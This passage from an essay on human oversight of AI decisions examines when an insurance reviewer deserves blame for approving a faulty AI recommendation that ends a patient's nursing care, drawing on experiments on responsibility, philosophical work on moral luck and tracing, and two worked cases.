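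Participants with one option felt much less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. The number of options accounted for about a third of the variation in how responsible participants felt. However, those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so the effect came from having no alternative.

All participants could formally reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. The insurer's reviewer also has one recommendation to approve or reject. She has a real choice if a rejection sends the case to someone who can decide it properly, but if the case comes straight back to her queue, she is in much the same position as the drone overseers with one option.

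Feeling responsible did not make people perform better. The participants with only one option made the most accurate decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the AI always left them with the right action. With a less reliable AI, the same restriction would have forced them to carry out its mistakes. A designer could also offer overseers two equally useless options, which would make them feel responsible and guilty without giving them more control.

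Overseers may also judge themselves more leniently than their colleagues do. In the fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, people working with an AI gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility but gave another employee in the same position 64.1. At a disciplinary meeting, the reviewer may sincerely feel that she only clicked a button, while everyone else may think she was there to stop the error.

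### From online scenarios to real cases

In most of these experiments, people read a short invented story online and answered within minutes. Real jurors hear witnesses and opposing lawyers, see the person they are judging and argue with each other before they decide. The jury in the Benavides case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, even though the driver had plainly stopped watching the road. Experiments with invented stories can show which facts tend to affect people's judgements, but they cannot predict a verdict.

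The size of the effects is also uncertain. Avery's comparisons of handoffs and instructions each rest on one small experiment, and the bias that Awad and colleagues measured shrank from 17 points to 3 in one of their later studies. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance and studied only bank loans.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, because the parties settle. Jurors' attitudes still matter, because lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they expect a jury would do. But settlements are usually private, so it is hard to find out whether having the power to check an AI costs overseers or their employers more money in practice.

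None of the experiments asked managers to decide whether to discipline one of their own staff. A real manager knows the person, may have set the workload and may need someone to blame. The German physicians are the closest thing to colleagues in this research, but they were judging a fictional doctor, and their judgments had no consequences for them.

Attitudes to AI may change too, although Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans in 2023 and 2024 as Tobia and colleagues had a few years earlier. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the extra responsibility people assign to humans might disappear or even reverse if an AI seems to have wide authority of its own. The growing use of AI agents could therefore reduce the blame overseers receive, but nobody has shown this yet.

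### What to record and disclose

Besides keeping a basic log, the insurer should record the reviewer's screen, how long she spent, when she saw the AI's recommendation and how many cases were still waiting. If she disagrees with the AI, she should write a sentence explaining why, so that others can judge her thinking. Otherwise, rejecting a warning that turned out to be correct looks careless.

The insurer should also keep the AI's warnings, even though they may help a patient sue, because the patient and the investigator need them as evidence. It can make the record fairer by storing how often the same kind of warning turns out to be false. A reviewer who dismissed one correct warning after 50 false ones made a more understandable mistake than one who dismissed the only warning of the month.

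Anyone judging the reviewer should learn the system's error rate for the kind of decision in question. A system that makes 20 errors in 10,000 recommendations is 99.8% accurate overall, but if all 20 are among the 1,000 recommendations to end nursing, one in 50 of those is wrong. The insurer should also disclose what share of the system's errors the reviewers catch.

These figures could also count against an overseer. In the 2025 study, the radiologist had at least read the scan. Jurors might react differently to a reviewer who knew that one recommendation in 50 was wrong and still never opened the notes. The insurer should disclose the same facts whether they help or hurt the overseer, because selective disclosure could influence the verdict.

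The order in which people receive the evidence may matter too. A disciplinary panel could first read the man's file as the reviewer saw it, with nothing highlighted, and write down what it would have decided before learning about the fall. This should reduce hindsight bias, although none of these experiments tested it. The panel could also read a short, balanced summary of the research on handoffs alongside the facts of the reviewer's own working conditions.

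The insurer should describe the check just as carefully to patients and the public. "A trained professional reviews every decision" sets a standard that its reviewers cannot meet in 4.8 minutes, and a patient's lawyer will quote it after a failure. A more accurate description would say how long reviewers have, what they can see and which decisions they can change. It should also say who chose the system and set the workload, because people can hardly take those choices into account when assigning blame if they don't know about them. In the second hospital experiment, people who learned about poor design blamed the hospital's board more.

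## Deciding whether an overseer deserves blame

The insurer's disciplinary panel now has the investigator's findings and must decide whether the reviewer deserves blame for the man's fall. The panel's first reactions are a poor guide, because people readily blame whoever was responsible for checking. The panel can instead use conditions for blame that philosophers have worked out, although philosophers disagree about some of the cases that matter most here.

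### Knowledge and control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility: the person must have had enough control over what she did and known enough about it. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) presents the same conditions as two everyday excuses: she couldn't help it, or she didn't know what would happen and nobody could have expected her to know.

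Most of the questions an organisation should ask about a check before a failure also help decide whether the reviewer deserves blame afterwards. Some are mainly about her knowledge, such as whether she had independent evidence and knew what a fault looks like. Others are mainly about her control, such as whether she had the time and authority to stop an output. Whether she had an incentive to look for faults matters less, because a badly designed bonus explains carelessness but doesn't excuse it.

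The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of to deserve blame: what she is doing, why it matters morally, what could follow from it, and what else she could do. A new reviewer might believe that "approve" sends the file to a doctor, when it actually ends the patient's nursing. She is unaware of what she is doing, and the blame belongs to whoever trained her. A reviewer who wrongly believes she may not reject anything is unaware of her alternatives, though philosophers dispute whether that always excuses her.

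Ignorance is sometimes the person's own fault. In an example by the philosopher George Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses. Some philosophers would blame her only if she had earlier done something that she knew might lead to this. Others would blame her if she could and should have remembered. The second standard suits oversight better, because noticing things is the overseer's job. Under the first, a reviewer who never thought about the notes would have a better excuse than one who worried about skipping them.

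The catch rate helps the panel judge whether the reviewer could have caught the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would not normally credit someone with an ability if she would succeed only very rarely in similar situations. If reviewers in her position catch 10% of errors like this one, it is hard to argue that she could have caught it. A catch rate of 60% shows that she was able to, but the panel still needs evidence that she did something a careful reviewer would not have done, such as leaving the notes unopened.

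Reviewers may have a low catch rate because they can't catch the errors or because they don't care enough to try. The insurer can test which by giving the same reviewers new probes, enough time and a good reason to look. They probably can't do the job if they still catch only 10%. If they now catch most of the errors, the panel still has to ask whether the improvement came from more time or more effort.

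### When acting would not have helped

Overseers usually face blame for something they did not do, which raises the question of whether they could have done it. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses a man, John, who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. The paper concludes that John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have succeeded.

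The reviewer could be in John's position. Suppose she never opened the notes, but the nurse's line about breathing trouble reached the file an hour after she approved the recommendation. She is to blame for not reading the notes but not for missing the fault, since reading them would not have revealed it. The same applies if any rejection would have had to go to a director who never answered.

The panel should therefore write two findings, one on what the reviewer failed to do and one on whether doing it would probably have prevented the harm. A single finding that "the reviewer failed to prevent the fall" combines these questions and makes skipping a step seem as serious as causing the injury.

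### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who had no control at the crucial moment may still be to blame. Fischer and Tognazzini give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He couldn't avoid the pedestrian by then, but he could have avoided getting drunk. Philosophers call it tracing when blame rests on an earlier choice like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this kind of responsibility derivative, because the person met the conditions for responsibility only at an earlier time.

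Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if the person controlled that choice and could reasonably have known where it was likely to lead. In the last second before the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez may have been unable to stop the car. But she had chosen to look at her phone earlier, and anyone whose job is to watch the road knows why that is dangerous.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail because the person could not have known what would follow. One of his examples is Jeff, who makes himself rude and inconsiderate at 15 to impress girls. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off staff cruelly without thinking about it. No teenager could have foreseen those layoffs, but Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that Jeff could have expected to treat some people badly.

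Their reply fits oversight well. A reviewer who stops opening the notes in March can know that some patient may lose nursing that he still needs, even if she cannot know that a particular man will fall in October. The reply needs a limit, because anyone who works with an AI system can foresee that something will go wrong somewhere. A sensible limit is to count only a risk that made the earlier choice wrong. Dan hit someone, and the risk of doing so is why he should not have got drunk before driving.

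Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* describes Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains these cases. On King's view, Vasquez did wrong by looking at a phone while she was in charge of a car, and the panel would need no separate theory to blame her for what followed. The difference matters little to a disciplinary panel, which has to identify a careless choice either way.

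### Whether taking an impossible job is such a choice

An organisation might argue that an overseer who could not do the job should never have accepted it. Suppose the reviewer signed a contract to check a hundred cases a day. She controlled that decision, at least if she could afford to turn the job down. But when she signed, she probably did not know how long the notes take to read, how often the system errs or what her screen would leave out. The insurer knew these things or could have found out. The job looked to her like ordinary checking, so she was not careless to accept it and had no reason to expect that doing so would hurt anyone.

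The answer changes if the person knows that the check is a sham. Suppose an insurer pays a senior doctor a large fee to lend her name and reputation to thousands of decisions, and she knows she will never read the files. She has other work and understands the risk to patients. Her blame does trace back to her decision to sign. It is no defence that the insurer would have found another doctor. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, endorses Michael Zimmerman's point that people are not excused because others are also doing wrong.

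An ordinary reviewer learns on the job, perhaps within a month, that she cannot read the notes in the time available. From then on, her choices matter more than the one she made when she signed. She can tell her manager in one email, so keeping quiet without good reason is a fault, though a small one if people who complain lose their jobs. Once she has reported the problem, most of the blame for later misses moves to her manager. She could still resign, but few people would expect a low-paid employee to give up her income over a risk that her employer knows about and accepts.

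If the software makes the overseer tick a box saying "I have read the notes", each false tick is a new act under her control, and it misleads everyone who relies on the log. Pressure from management may partly excuse it. She would do better to leave the box empty and let the case wait, if the insurer permits that.

Managers meet the conditions for tracing blame to an earlier choice much better than reviewers do. The head of claims set the pace at a hundred cases a day, could have set a different one, and could foresee from the low share of errors that reviewers caught that patients would be harmed.

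### One harmful approval among 5,000

Suppose 5,000 reviewers each approve one recommendation in ten seconds without opening the notes, though all had time to read them. The recommendation was sound in 4,999 cases, but in the other a patient loses nursing he needs and is badly hurt. Nobody could have known beforehand which case it would be, so every reviewer took the same risk. If the injury amounts to €50,000 of harm, each approval carried an expected harm of €10, but usually only the reviewer whose patient was hurt would face a hearing.

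Philosophers call this moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), most people accept that we should judge others only for what they could control. Yet most also blame a negligent driver who kills a child more than an equally negligent driver who meets nobody on the road.

One response is to accept that luck can affect blame. Hartman argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian is more blameworthy than one who drives just as recklessly and kills nobody. This view agrees with ordinary judgements and with many laws, which punish murder more severely than attempted murder. But it also means the unlucky reviewer is more blameworthy than 4,999 people who behaved exactly as she did, and a panel would struggle to explain why to her.

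Zimmerman avoids this by separating how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. The unlucky reviewer is responsible for more, including an injury, but she is no more blameworthy than the others. Blameworthiness is the better basis for discipline. If the reviewers chose to spend ten seconds, all 5,000 deserve the same warning, including the 4,999 who have so far been treated too leniently.

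The philosopher Henning Jensen raises a practical objection. He agrees that two equally negligent drivers are equally culpable, but points out that everyone takes some small risks, and blaming people for all of them would demand so much care that nobody could function. Punishing only those who cause harm limits blame. This is a good reason not to hold 5,000 disciplinary hearings, but an insurer can respond to ten-second approvals without punishing anyone, by talking to the reviewers and checking why they rush.

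Harm can also be evidence that a person was more careless than others. Here the log already shows that all 5,000 took ten seconds, so the injury is no further evidence about the reviewer. Panels may need a reminder of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Kneer and Machery in which people who compared a harmful and a harmless version of the same act tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one version blamed the agent more when the act caused harm, mainly because they thought the agent had been more negligent. The insurer should therefore show the panel other reviewers' approval times.

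The unlucky reviewer does owe the injured man something that her colleagues don't. She took part in injuring him, and it would be callous to dismiss that as bad luck. Bernard Williams called the appropriate feeling agent-regret, and illustrated it with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Susan Wolf adds that a decent person takes more responsibility for the results of her actions than justice requires. Critics reply that if the reviewer ought to blame herself more, others may blame her more too. But she can owe the man an apology and an explanation without having behaved any worse than her colleagues.

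### If not the overseer, then who?

When an overseer is excused, a victim may still want to know who is to blame. The answer may be nobody. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that we normally hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did not cause it.

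Matthias anticipates the suggestion that a human expert should check the machine. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. Supervision also fails when a machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to supervise. The best argument for accepting a responsibility gap is that closing it may mean punishing people for things they could not control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, whose users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what the agents do.

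However, people can deserve blame without having complete control. Matthias accepts that a learning machine's errors can be predicted statistically but thinks this doesn't help assign responsibility. The debate about Jeff suggests otherwise. An insurer that measures 20 errors in every 10,000 recommendations cannot tell which patients will suffer, but it knows that some will, and it chose to go ahead. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. A real responsibility gap remains only where everyone took proper care and the harm was unforeseeable. Nobody is then to blame, and insurance or public funds can compensate the victim.

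That points towards the designers and managers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) compares them to parents, who may have taught a child badly, trusted it with something dangerous or failed to supervise it. It assigns liability to the people whose decisions shaped the system's general tendencies, even if they did not choose the particular output. The case for this view is that these people had time to think, data on errors and the power to change the arrangement, all of which the overseer lacked. An overseer can still be to blame, because the comparison also covers careless supervision. In one example in *Acting with AI* (2026), a person's share of the fault depends on whether she was in a position to exercise meaningful judgement.

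Blame is hard to assign in large organisations because they divide their decisions among many people. The head of claims may have set the pace to meet a budget that the board approved, using figures from a supplier. If the insurer picks one middle manager to punish, it may create a moral crumple zone one level higher. An investigator can reduce this risk by asking managers the same questions they ask reviewers.

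Kiener thinks AI failures leave too many people responsible, rather than too few, as is usually feared. He defends a duty to answer that does not depend on fault. A person has this duty if she helped cause a harm that her role obliged her to guard against. Williams's lorry driver meets this test, and so do the reviewer, her manager and the engineers. Kiener adds that one person's duty to answer does not reduce another's. This view is attractive for overseers because the reviewer can explain to the man what happened without anyone having decided that she did wrong.

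The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. This reply works well for a manager who can redesign the check, but less well for a reviewer who controls neither her workload nor her screen, and whose only precaution may have been to complain. Kiener concedes that nobody can question everyone involved and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The reviewer is the easiest person to find, so an insurer that asks only her for an answer has effectively blamed her. It should ask the people with the most authority first.

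Strict individual liability would make the overseer pay or face a penalty for every fault she lets through, however careful she was. In its favour, it avoids disputes about excuses and gives the last person who could stop a harm a strong reason to try. It might also protect patients indirectly, because reviewers who knew they would be liable for every miss would refuse impossible jobs or demand more time, and insurers might have to offer better conditions.

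But a reviewer who needs her wages has little power to bargain, and she could not pay for a serious injury. A heavy penalty may also lead her to reject everything. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the people behind AI agents, argues that holding a person liable "supplies no deterrence" where preventing the harm was impracticable. Making the organisation strictly liable instead keeps most of the benefits, because it can pay the victim and change how the check is done. *Acting with AI* finds strict liability most useful where nobody can reconstruct how the person and the AI interacted, because victims would otherwise get nothing.

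These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. The organisation can compensate the man without proof of fault, and everyone who had a part in the failure can owe him an explanation, even though only those who met both conditions deserve blame.

### Two reviewers

Ruth and Daniel are invented reviewers at two insurers. Each approved a recommendation to end a patient's nursing care, and both patients fell. In each case, an AI-written summary had left out the patient's breathing trouble, which was on the third page of the nursing notes.

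| Question | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| How much time did the reviewer have? | 4.8 minutes, for notes that take 15 to read | 15 minutes |
| Did the reviewer know what to look for? | No training on real faults | Training on real faults, and a warning the week before about missing breathing trouble |
| Could the reviewer reject the output? | On paper, but rejections counted against her | Yes, and colleagues did so every month |
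| What did the reviewer do? | Read the summary and the first page of notes | Approved after 20 seconds without opening the notes |
| How many such errors do comparable reviewers catch? | 10%, as her managers had known since March | 80% |

Ruth does not deserve blame for the miss. She did not have time to reach the line that mattered, and nine in ten comparable reviewers would have missed it too. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that nothing was wrong, from an excuse, which admits a wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. Ruth has an excuse, because the approval was still wrong. Her insurer therefore cannot treat her lack of blame as proof that the check worked.

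She did not complain about the workload, which would normally count against her a little. But her managers already had the 10% figure and had done nothing about it for months, so a complaint would probably have changed nothing.

Daniel has neither a justification nor an excuse. He knew about the fault, had time to look for it and could have rejected the recommendation at no risk to himself. He deserves blame for not opening the notes. He also deserves blame for missing the error, because a reviewer who did the job properly would very likely have caught it. His insurer shares the blame, since it knew a week earlier that summaries were leaving out breathing trouble and kept using them, but that doesn't make Daniel less blameworthy.

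| Who owes it | In Ruth's case | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | An honest account of what she read, and regret if the patient wants to hear it | An honest account, an apology, and acceptance of a proportionate penalty such as a formal warning |
| The manager | An explanation of why the pace stayed the same after March, and probably a penalty | An explanation of whether anyone had noticed 20-second approvals, and a check on the rest of the team |
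| The organisation | Compensation, a statement clearing Ruth, and no more endings of nursing until the check works | Compensation, a repaired summary, an explanation for the delay, and a review of Daniel's other approvals |

Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that nobody can use them as scapegoats. Ruth's insurer should have told her this before her first case. Baum and colleagues argue that an organisation should delay using a high-risk system if people cannot properly oversee it.

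Both verdicts could change if a careful investigator found different facts. Ruth would deserve blame if she had seen the line about breathing trouble and approved anyway, or if she had told the quality manager that reviewers had plenty of time. She would also deserve some blame if she regularly finished her queue by lunchtime and went home.

The case against Daniel would be weaker if the warning had gone to an old email address, or if his manager had ordered the team that morning to clear a backlog without opening files. It would also be weaker if most of his colleagues missed the same error in their ordinary queue, because the panel would then have to ask whether the 80% figure came from probes that were too easy. But he would deserve no less blame if the patient had happened not to fall, so the insurer should be willing to give him the same warning after a random audit.

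### Credit for failures that never happen

A fair judgement of Ruth or Daniel should include the errors they stopped, but organisations probably seldom count these. When a reviewer correctly rejects a recommendation to withdraw a patient's nurse, the patient never learns that he nearly lost her, and nobody can identify a fall that her care prevented. The insurer may even see the rejection as a cost, because it keeps paying for the nurse.

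Suppose each of the original insurer's five reviewers meets 48 faulty recommendations a year and catches 60% of them. Each reviewer stops about 29 and misses about 19. If one wrongful ending in 20 leads to a serious injury, each reviewer will have about one injury on record a year. At the same rate, her 29 correct rejections will have prevented one or two. Someone who looks only at injuries would conclude that she hurts a patient every year, although patients would be considerably worse off without her.

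The argument about moral luck also applies to credit. A reviewer who reads the notes, finds a real reason for doubt and rejects the recommendation deserves credit for being careful, even if the patient turns out not to have needed the nursing. A reviewer who rejects an output at random deserves no credit, even if she happens to stop a serious error.

The insurer can give credit by having someone check a sample of each reviewer's decisions, including approvals, and tell the reviewer which were right. At a disciplinary hearing, the panel should see the reviewer's correct overrides and probe results before it decides on a penalty. A strong record would not excuse Daniel for leaving the notes unopened, but it would suggest that this was an isolated lapse, and a milder warning would be fair.
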